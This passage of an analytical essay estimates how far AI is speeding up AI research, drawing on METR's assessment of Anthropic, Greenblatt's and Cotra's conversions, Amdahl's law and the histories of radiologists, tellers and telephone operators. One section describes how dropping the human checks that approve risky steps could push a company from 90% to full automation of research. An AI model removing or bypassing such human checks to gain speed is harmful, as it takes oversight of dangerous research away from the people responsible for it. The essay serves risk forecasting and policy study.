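How well a remaining task is done can also matter. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, each task has a quality between 0 and 1, and output depends on the product of these qualities. If a project has ten tasks, each 95% reliable, the chance that everything works is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Raising each task's reliability to 99% increases that chance by half, to about 90%.

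If AI did nine of a project's ten tasks perfectly and a person did the tenth with 60% reliability, the whole project would be only 60% reliable. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), point out that people do the remaining tasks better when they have more time for them. If the person used the time saved to reach 90%, the project's reliability would also rise to 90%, an improvement of half, even though AI did none of the tenth task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a company can't judge the value of automating one task in isolation, and that it may do better to automate several tasks at once or none. They also conclude that partial automation can raise workers' pay, because the tasks left to them become more valuable, and that measures which just add up the automatable tasks in a job overstate how many workers machines will displace.

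That is a serious objection to using a task share to measure replacement. It matters less when the share is used to warn about speed, because in this model automation can make the whole operation far more productive while the person stays in the job.

The O-ring model fits a large training run well, because one error in the data or settings can waste months of computing. It is a poor fit for the search for faster code, where AI can discard failed attempts with little loss.

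### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, which is some evidence on substitution between coding and other work. Kwa, who works at METR, assumes that researchers used to spend about half of their time coding. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, code output could at most have doubled. Researchers would have spent all the time they saved on other work, which would have doubled that work and the code needed for it.

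An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the proportions aren't fixed. Kwa estimates that σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that AI had made coding more than 23 times faster and that researchers now spent less than 17% of their time on it, and he believes neither. On these assumptions, researchers' total output would be about 2.8 times as high as without AI, which barely changes for σ between 0.5 and 2. His central estimate is lower, about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

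The amount of code written is a weak measure of output. In METR's trial of AI tools in early 2025, a small group of programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as wordy, an eightfold rise in code is only about a 4.4-fold rise in real output, and Kwa's estimate of the gain falls to around twofold. People also ask AI for code of little value, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Code like that could increase the amount written eightfold without replacing any other research work.

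The estimate also depends heavily on how much time coding used to take. If it had taken seven eighths of a researcher's time, an eightfold increase would be possible even with fixed proportions. That share seems too high for a typical researcher, though it may be about right for some engineers. Even if code can replace some of a researcher's other work, it may be a poor substitute for deciding which problems are worth solving.

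### The April dispute

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff put their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold. A March survey of 130 people on its research teams gave the same figure for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Yet the company judged that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about fortyfold.

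In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes both numbers. He thinks the staff's productivity gain was probably much smaller than fourfold, and that doubling progress would take a gain much smaller than fortyfold.

Part of the disagreement is about what "four times as productive" means. Greenblatt prefers to measure how much faster every employee would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to do as well without AI as it does with it. A researcher might truthfully say that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, but without AI they would have chosen different work. Greenblatt guessed that the gain on his measure was about 1.55-fold.

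He then converts a gain for researchers into a gain for AI progress in two steps. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so he assumes that

speed of research = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45,

where both inputs are measured relative to their level without AI's help. If labour is worth four times as much and computing is unchanged, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. But he attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to research. The other third comes from using more computing power to train models, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore

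(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast.

Doubling progress requires research to go 2.5 times as fast and labour to be worth about 5.3 times as much. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about an eightfold increase. So if the staff's fourfold gain had been real on his measure, Anthropic would already have been close to its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Greenblatt says the exponents are guesses, and he considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold labour gain would then speed up progress by 1.3 to 2.1 times. The same formula gives Anthropic's fortyfold requirement if the exponent is about 0.25, slightly below that range. Anthropic didn't publish the model behind its number, and it may have defined "productivity" more loosely than Greenblatt did. He asked the company to explain the number or let outsiders review it.

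The staff's estimates are also hard to trust. METR (2026) reports that in its early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more now, but its attempt to repeat the trial produced only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure the time spent by people who ran several agents at once.

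### What METR found at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

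The main published measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz points out that unreleased models were important to this result. Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and the latest internal models raised it to 1.9. Anyone who looked only at released models could have concluded that ability had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and that the underlying rate had not changed.

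The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the drop may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Models also already get almost everything right on many of the tests, which makes further improvement hard to measure.

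All of this concerns well-specified tasks. A doubling on those tasks might correspond to a smaller gain on messy work, where the goals are less clear.

METR's case also rests on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but one member of its team had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

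Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI speeds up its research was closer to METR's than its public statement was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company stated in a public report that AI had sped up its research, though less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

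The doubling makes the fortyfold estimate from April look too high. Cotra reports that by the autumn, Anthropic's staff informally put their gain from internal models at about twelvefold. If progress had doubled with a twelvefold gain, or a smaller one if staff exaggerate, then doubling it didn't require a fortyfold gain. Greenblatt's conversion looks more accurate, but his forecast looks too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

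Cotra uses a similar conversion to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Doubling overall progress through research alone requires research to go about two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and computing matter equally, so the labour gain has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers need a still larger gain to keep up the pace as they use up the easier ideas. Cotra guesses that today they need about a tenfold gain, equivalent to everyone at the company doing ten days' work each day.

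However, METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI's share of a doubling raised the pace to 1.8 times its original level, Greenblatt's formula would require a labour gain of about 4.2-fold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The evidence is consistent with a labour gain of anywhere from roughly fourfold to tenfold.

Whichever end is right, this gain can't have come only from the work that AI led. AI led 26% of the work in August (p = 0.26), so even if it had done that part instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. A gain of fourfold or more must have come mostly from tasks that people and AI did together, which made up most of the rest. In Amdahl's law, p is the share of work that gets faster, regardless of who leads it, so a company that reports only the share AI leads may be leaving out most of the acceleration.

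### Computing power

Computing power isn't a task, so lists of tasks don't include it, but an AI that wrote a perfect request for computing time could still have to wait for the chips.

Suppose a ten-day project consists of four days of human work and six days of running experiments. If AI did all the human work instantly, the project would still take six days, and the company would complete such projects only 1.7 times as fast. The role would count as fully automated under either definition, but the speedup would be smaller than the one METR found at Anthropic when people still held every research job.

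Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how tight this limit is. The limited data available suggest that software improvements alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can learn a lot from much smaller experiments, but nobody knows how far that will continue. Training runs can also take three months or more, though a company can keep improving a model after its main run instead of starting again.

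AI can also reduce the computing time that experiments need. Code that trains a model twice as fast has the same effect as twice the chips for that experiment, and Claude is very good at speeding up training code in Anthropic's small-scale test. The gains are probably smaller for production code that engineers have already spent years improving.

Growth in computing may also have caused part of the doubling. METR ruled out only faster growth in training computing, but researchers use computing for experiments too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more computing for research. Allowing for this added computing, he estimates that AI itself caused less than half of the acceleration.

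By Greenblatt's formula, labour has to be worth 5.3 times as much to make research 2.5 times as fast with no extra computing. If computing for experiments also rises 2.5-fold above its usual trend, a 2.5-fold labour gain is enough, and Cotra's estimate of how much AI has sped up researchers would be much too high. But Tadepalli infers the extra computing from the company's incentives. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and other research, which might have helped settle this, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

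Even if Tadepalli is right, the extra computing may have been worth buying only because AI could use it. Attributing this part of the gain to computing is fair when deciding what to regulate, since a limit on research computing would then slow progress considerably. It is less reassuring as a forecast because, as Kwa notes, computing is roughly tripling every year. On Greenblatt's exponents, that multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year, whatever AI does, and faster researchers would increase it further.

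METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at computing, human judgement or something else.

### When 90% would be dangerous

Greenblatt's conversion and Amdahl's law together give an estimate of how automating a given share of tasks would change the pace of AI progress. The table uses the harshest assumption about the remaining human tasks, that nothing can replace them and AI doesn't speed them up at all. It also assumes no extra computing power.

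| Share of work that AI speeds up | How much faster that share becomes | Gain for researchers | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | no limit | 5 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 3 times | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 90% | no limit | 10 | 2.7 |
| 95% | no limit | 20 | 3.8 |

Automating a 90% share would be enough to double the pace of progress if AI made that work ten times faster, even if the remaining tenth got no faster. A company that treats a doubling as dangerous shouldn't wait until the last task is automated to act. If other work can partly replace the human tasks, the pace rises further. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and AI 100 times faster, the pace would be about 4.5 times the old rate instead of 2.6.

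On these assumptions, a 90% share can't produce the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate for the period after full automation, so someone who worries mainly about an explosion of that size has a better reason to watch the last tasks. The required share also depends on the conversion. If Anthropic had been right in April that a doubling requires a fortyfold gain, AI would have had to speed up at least 97.5% of the work, since 1 ÷ 0.025 = 40.

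A 90% share could also be fairly harmless if AI made the work only a little faster, if experiments were already waiting for chips, or if the share counted tasks instead of hours. For example, if AI did nine tasks out of ten, but those nine had taken only half of the time, researchers could at most double their output, and AI progress would be about 1.3 times as fast.

What people do in the remaining tenth also matters. If they check results and approve risky steps, the time they take is part of what keeps the research safe. But the faster AI gets, the greater the speedup from skipping those checks. In the 100-hour project, when AI is ten times faster, dropping the ten human hours cuts the time from 19 hours to nine, which is about twice as fast. When AI is 100 times faster, dropping them cuts the time from 10.9 hours to 0.9, which is twelve times as fast. A company that stopped checking to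 gain this speed could go from a tolerable 90% automation to a dangerous 100% without any further improvement in its AI.

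## Radiology and other jobs that outlasted the automation of their core tasks

Economic models give a very wide range of estimates for how much the last human tasks would slow AI research. Past automation provides another kind of evidence, because machines have taken over the main task of several jobs while people kept doing the rest. Radiologists, who interpret medical scans, are the best-known example because of a famous forecast that AI would soon make them obsolete.

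### Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do radiologists' tasks better than people within five years, or ten at most.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice would have been bad even if the prediction had been only a few years early. American radiologists spend five or six years in specialist training, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would have run out of new radiologists by about 2022, whatever AI could do by then.

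According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton said in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he explained that he hadn't allowed for doctors ordering more scans when reading them gets cheaper. He also knew little about the job, and his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't particularly like people and only read scans.

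Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists looking at a few very tricky ones. But he thinks radiologists will keep doing other work, such as discussing treatments, and he doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer of them. In 2016 he claimed that AI would take over the main task and assumed that the job would then disappear, but he now defends only the claim about the task.

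### Radiology ten years later

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports a larger increase at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016.

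Radiologists' average pay has risen too, up 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, according to a survey by the medical website Medscape. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a lower average of about $354,000 for May 2023, but its survey leaves out self-employed people, such as partners who own their practices. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 open positions, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

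Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand for radiologists than their number, which depends on how many people hospitals train. If AI had reduced demand, there might still have been just as many radiologists for years, but they would probably have earned less and had fewer jobs to choose from.

American programmes also offered a record 1,478 radiology training places in 2026, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). But they left 35 places empty that year, whereas in 2022 they had filled all but one of about 1,300 (AuntMinnie, 2026). APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, found that the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology had fallen by 15.5% since 2023. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists discourages students, though nobody has shown that this caused the fall.

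The number of AI tools for radiology has grown quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 medical devices that use AI in September 2026, and 76% of them, or more than 1,200, were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Nine months earlier, Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reported 1,039 radiology tools. But only about half of American radiologists use any AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, so the number of approved tools is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does.

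### How much of the job is reading scans?

In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa reports that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. The figure comes from Dhanoa and colleagues, who followed 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals in 2012. The radiologists spent the rest of their time on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching, and deciding how technicians should carry out each scan.

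In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Stanford radiologist Langlotz (2025) averaged the same study with one of a single trainee specialising in brain scans and got a very different answer. He put 66.7% of the time in the category "perform and interpret the study", which is broader than reading images because it includes carrying out procedures. Another estimate, cited in *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, is that other tasks and interruptions take up to half of a radiologist's time.

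Even for a long-established profession whose work researchers have timed, the main task could be about a third of the job or two thirds of it. AI that did all of that task would meet a 60% task-share threshold by Langlotz's figure but fall far short of it by Mousa's. Fifteen people are also too few to represent the whole profession. A reader of Mousa's essay pointed out that many radiologists now work from home, reading scans all day with almost no patient contact, much like Hinton's former student.

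In Langlotz's figures, talking to patients takes 0.2% of a radiologist's time, or about five minutes in a 40-hour week, while talking to other staff takes nearly 12%. People who defend the job often mention its human side. Reincke, for example, says a computer can't hold a patient's hand when they're crying. That is an important part of her work, since she performs procedures on patients. But if residual tasks protect most radiologists, those tasks are mainly advising colleagues and organising scans, which AI could partly take over. Langlotz assumes, for instance, that AI could cut the time spent choosing scan settings by 60%.

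### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence on what AI can do for the main task comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

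Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. These are often cancers that screening missed. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that screening with AI was not substantially worse.

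AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The standard is two readings per woman, so a 44% cut leaves an average of about 1.1. Nearly all the saving therefore came from dropping the second radiologist. American hospitals usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so to make a similar saving they would have to let AI clear some scans alone, which the trial didn't test.

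A yes-or-no score on each task captures this result poorly. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so under a strict standard AI hasn't automated the task and scores 0, even though nearly half of the human work was gone and the results were better. A whole-role definition would show no change, and a task-share definition would show one only if it gave partial credit.

Gommers told AJMC that AI could ease the pressure on radiologists and let them focus on other clinical tasks. That is more likely than dismissals in a profession with many vacancies.

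### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Mousa explains that most of the tools look for one finding in one kind of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. About 60% of the tools deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Their accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital that supplied their training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

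Good test results had misled people about such tools before. An earlier generation of mammogram-reading software did well in trials in the 1990s. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for its use. By 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Wide use of a tool therefore doesn't show that it contributes much.

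Law and liability are separate obstacles that better software wouldn't automatically remove. The FDA allows most AI tools to be sold only if a doctor reads the scan and signs the report. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices went through the agency's streamlined review, in which the maker compares its device with one already on sale. A tool that works without a doctor has to meet a much higher standard, partly because a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

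Insurers add two more obstacles. The US public insurers, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so a hospital that relied on AI alone would lose income even if the AI were perfect. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

People disagree about how much these rules matter. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". If he is right, the rules are protecting jobs that AI could already do. His claim is hard to believe for radiology as a whole, because most tools are narrow, but it is more plausible for screening mammograms. Like approval rules at an AI company, these rules limit what AI is allowed to do regardless of its ability, so AI may be closer to automating the job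 than the labour market suggests.

Growing demand is a different sort of cause. It doesn't keep any task in human hands, but it explains why saving time on each scan hasn't reduced the number of jobs. The relation is simple:

hours of human work = number of scans × human time per scan.

When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists got much faster. At Vancouver General Hospital their productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. But doctors ordered more scans because the results came back sooner, and the number per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: making something more efficient can increase the total resources people put into it. An ageing population and wider health insurance have also increased demand, so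 greater efficiency explains only part of the increase.

Demand for imaging may not always grow fast enough to offset the hours AI saves. Langlotz expects AI to cut the hours needed for a given amount of imaging by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Imaging would have to grow by about 49% (1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.49) to keep total hours the same. CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, and growth at that rate would add about 41% in five years, so total hours would fall by about 5%. Langlotz concludes that growth will probably more than make up for the savings. That is reasonable if hospitals adopt AI more slowly than his model assumes, as he expects. But many of his estimates come from his own judgement because nobody has measured the effects, and if AI saved 49%, total hours would fall by more than a quarter at the same rate of growth.

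### Bank tellers

Bank tellers outlasted the automation of their core task by decades before their numbers fell. Cash machines spread through the United States from the 1970s and took over much of the work of dispensing cash. *Toil and Technology* (2015), by the economist James Bessen, reports that the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes left the total number of tellers in urban branches almost the same, at about 93% of its 1988 level (0.65 × 1.43). The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling products and dealing with customers' problems.

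Banks opened the new branches partly because of cash machines and partly because American states and the federal government were relaxing the rules on where branches could open. Without that change, many more tellers might have lost their jobs to the machines.

Then customers began to bank on their phones. According to official figures, the United States had more than 550,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023. As customers stopped coming to the branch, tellers lost much of the selling and problem-solving that cash machines had left to them, without banking apps having to take over those tasks.

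The same could happen to the research tasks that people still do. If agents tested thousands of variations instead of choosing experiments carefully, for instance, several of those tasks could become unnecessary at once, even if the list of them had looked reassuring until then.

### Elevator and telephone operators

Automation has very rarely eliminated an entire occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen looked at the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared for different reasons. For example, people stopped wanting boarding houses, and the telephone made the telegraph obsolete.

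The elevator operator's job consisted mostly of one task, which machines eventually took over completely. The job still took about half a century to largely disappear after the introduction of elevators that passengers could work themselves, partly because people didn't trust those elevators. Operators were still useful for reassuring passengers, but only until passengers got used to working the elevators themselves.

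Bessen counted an occupation as surviving if anyone still did it, so his finding that automation eliminated only one in 270 is weaker evidence than it sounds that AI won't fully automate researchers. Telephone operators count as surviving, though there are now only a few thousand of them, down from hundreds of thousands in 1950.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines what happened to telephone operators when their work was automated. Connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network, which eliminated most of the operators' jobs in the cities that got them. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards, when these jobs were gone, found other work, mainly in offices and services.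 The operators who had lost their jobs were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid work or not working at all.

Even then, telephone operation was not automated under a strict whole-role definition, because people still handled some calls. Such a definition would be useless for predicting the effects on the telephone network or the women who worked in it, since under it no automation would have occurred even after AT&T had cut most of the operators in a city.

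In another paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross ask why AT&T took nearly a century to replace manual operation completely after inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s. Operators' work was tied to almost every other part of the business, so AT&T had to adapt the business and the equipment to each other before the machines were useful. At first, the machines also paid off only in large cities. As a result, the operators' job lasted for decades after machines could do its core task.

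### Translators

Translators are closer to AI researchers in some ways, because they work with text on a computer and most need no licence. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) found that translators' employment grew more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that without machine translation, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023.

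In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

Many translators are freelancers, so clients can give them less work without dismissing anyone. Clients also pay some of them to correct machine translations, usually for less than they would pay for a new translation. Someone who used to translate and now corrects machine output still counts as a translator in the statistics, so counting people by job title can miss a large change in what they do and how much they earn.

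### Comparing a hospital with an AI company

Most of the things that protected radiologists are weaker at an AI company.

| What protected the job | Radiology | An AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks | At least a third of the time goes on work other than reading scans | Choosing experiments, checking results and working with colleagues |
| Narrow tools | Most tools look for one finding | One model can write code, run experiments and analyse results |
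| Licensing and liability | A doctor has to sign most reports | Researchers need no licence, and the company sets most of the approval rules |
| Payment rules | Public insurers require a doctor's reading | The company pays for its own research, whoever does it |
| Growing demand | More scans mean more work for radiologists | More research could mean more work for AI |

Radiology and AI research are most alike in the tasks that remain after automation. The hypothetical junior researcher keeps only 17.5% of the week after AI takes over coding, analysis, reading and writing, but people who considered only radiologists' main task also thought radiologists were easier to replace than they were.

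The difference in tools probably matters more. To automate another task, a hospital usually has to buy another product, test it on its own scans and train staff to use it. An AI company can use a new general-purpose model for many tasks at once. Its work is also already digital, with no patients to examine and few machines to install. General-purpose medical models may eventually let hospitals automate many tasks at once too, which is one reason not to treat radiology's first ten years as a guide to its next ten.

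An AI company can also reorganise work around AI more easily than AT&T could, because it writes most of its own software and can quickly drop a meeting or an approval. It still has reasons to be careful, since a bad training run is expensive and a dangerous model could harm the public. But it can mostly decide for itself whether to let AI work alone, without having to persuade regulators and insurers as a hospital would.

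Mousa gives content moderation as an example of work with fewer obstacles to automation. Machines make 94% of the decisions about removing posts on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. These are shares of decisions, not of a moderator's job, but they suggest how far automation can go when a company controls the whole process and can tolerate mistakes. AI research allows more control than radiology, but many of its decisions are harder than a moderator's and its mistakes have more serious consequences.

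Growing demand is the least comforting reason for jobs to last, because the number of AI researchers might stay the same or rise while the amount of research grows many times over. AI companies want far more research than their staff can do, so researchers could keep their jobs for a long time, each directing more and more AI. Extra demand in radiology creates human work because a person reads nearly every scan, whereas an AI company can meet much of the extra demand for research by running more agents. Anthropic still had people in all its research jobs when its pace of progress doubled.

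The job title could also survive while entry-level positions disappear. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, warns that AI may be closing off entry to medical imaging by taking over the routine work that beginners once learned from. The article gives no direct evidence of this, and its main example is a shortage of the technicians who take the scans. Hospitals have to train beginners because nobody can become a radiologist without specialist training. An AI company has no such obligation, so it could stop hiring junior researchers as soon as AI became more useful than they were, while still employing many senior researchers.

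People whose jobs survive automation may still be poor at checking the software's work. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with software prompts found about half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest when the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clean. Researchers who review AI's work could make the same mistake. The Swedish trial shows that better tools and a better division of work can produce the opposite result, so a company would have to test its own reviewers to find out whether AI made their checks better or worse.

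### The tasks nobody thought of

Someone could accept all these differences and still expect AI researchers to be hard to replace, because outsiders nearly always overlook part of a job. David Autor, a labour economist quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), argues that forecasts of job automation often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do". John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, told The Pennsylvania Gazette (*Premature Autopsy*) that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". They knew how to make software recognise a dog or a sailboat, but didn't realise how much the meaning of an X-ray depends on the patient's history.

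Telephone operators did so much besides connecting calls that AT&T had to change much of its business to manage without them. There is no obvious reason to think AI research lacks similar hidden tasks, and researchers may not know how much their work depends on what they learn from colleagues over lunch.

But AI researchers who forecast the automation of AI research at least know the job, whereas Hinton was judging radiology from one former student. They can also find hidden tasks by giving AI more of the work and seeing where it fails, then try to train the next model to do those tasks. A hospital can't retrain its software whenever it discovers a gap, partly because the maker may need new FDA approval.

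Hidden tasks are therefore a good reason to expect AI to reach the whole-role threshold later than a task list suggests, but a much weaker reason to expect its effects to come later, because cash machines and telephone switches transformed their industries while people still did tasks the machines couldn't.

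## How the choice moves the trigger date

Hidden tasks push back the date on which AI can do a whole research job. The delay depends on how much harder the hardest tasks are than the typical one, and on how fast AI improves. A simple model shows how the two combine, but it is only illustrative because nobody has measured its inputs.

### From half the tasks to the last one

Suppose AI takes over each task once it can handle work of a certain length, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The required lengths follow a lognormal distribution, so the number of doublings between each task and the median follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of three doublings. If the median task requires AI to handle eight hours of work, about two thirds of the tasks require between one hour and 64 hours. The length AI can handle doubles every four months.

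Start counting on the day AI can do half of the tasks. AI takes over a task that is z standard deviations harder than the median after

4 × 3 × z months.

AI takes over 80% of the tasks after about 10 months (z = 0.84) and 90% after about 15 months (z = 1.28). The whole-role threshold is met only when AI takes over the hardest task. If there are 60 independent tasks, the hardest is on average 2.32 standard deviations above the median, so AI takes it over after about 28 months. A company with an 80% threshold would act about a year and a half before one that waited for every task.

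The whole-role date is also harder to predict because it depends on a single task. In four cases out of five, the last of the 60 tasks is automated after 21 to 35 months, while the 80% date usually stays within about three months of its average.

With 378 independent tasks, the number on Anthropic's list, AI automates the last one after about 35 months. The dates for 80% and 90% don't change, but the whole-role date gets later because a longer list is more likely to include a very hard task. This assumes the extra entries cover work the shorter list left out. If they only split existing tasks into pieces, no piece takes longer to automate than the task it came from, so the whole-role date can't get later. It could get earlier, because nobody would be testing whether AI can put the pieces together.

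### What narrows the gap

Research tasks aren't independent. Writing code and debugging it draw on many of the same skills, so if one turns out to be harder for AI than expected, the other probably will too. Suppose half the variance in difficulty is common to all tasks. That half moves every task's automation date by the same amount, so only the other half contributes to the spread between tasks. The spread shrinks from 3 doublings to about 2.1 (3 × √0.5), and the gap between automating 80% of 60 tasks and automating the last one shrinks from about 18 months to between 12 and 13.

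Faster progress narrows the gap as well, because the same number of doublings takes fewer months. This table gives the months after AI can do half of the tasks:

| Assumption | 80% | 90% | Last of 60 | Last of 378 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles every 7 months | 18 | 27 | 49 | 62 |
| Every 4 months | 10 | 15 | 28 | 35 |
| Every 4 months, half of the variance shared | 7 | 11 | 20 | 25 |
| Every 3 months | 8 | 12 | 21 | 27 |

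Four months is a reasonable middle value for the time it takes the length of tasks AI can complete to double. Chan and colleagues report that this length, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Epoch AI finds a smaller change in the same measure, a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five.

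A stricter reliability standard can delay every trigger date without changing the gap between the definitions. If a company tolerates so few errors that AI can handle tasks only a quarter as long as it otherwise could, every date moves later by two doublings of task length, or eight months.

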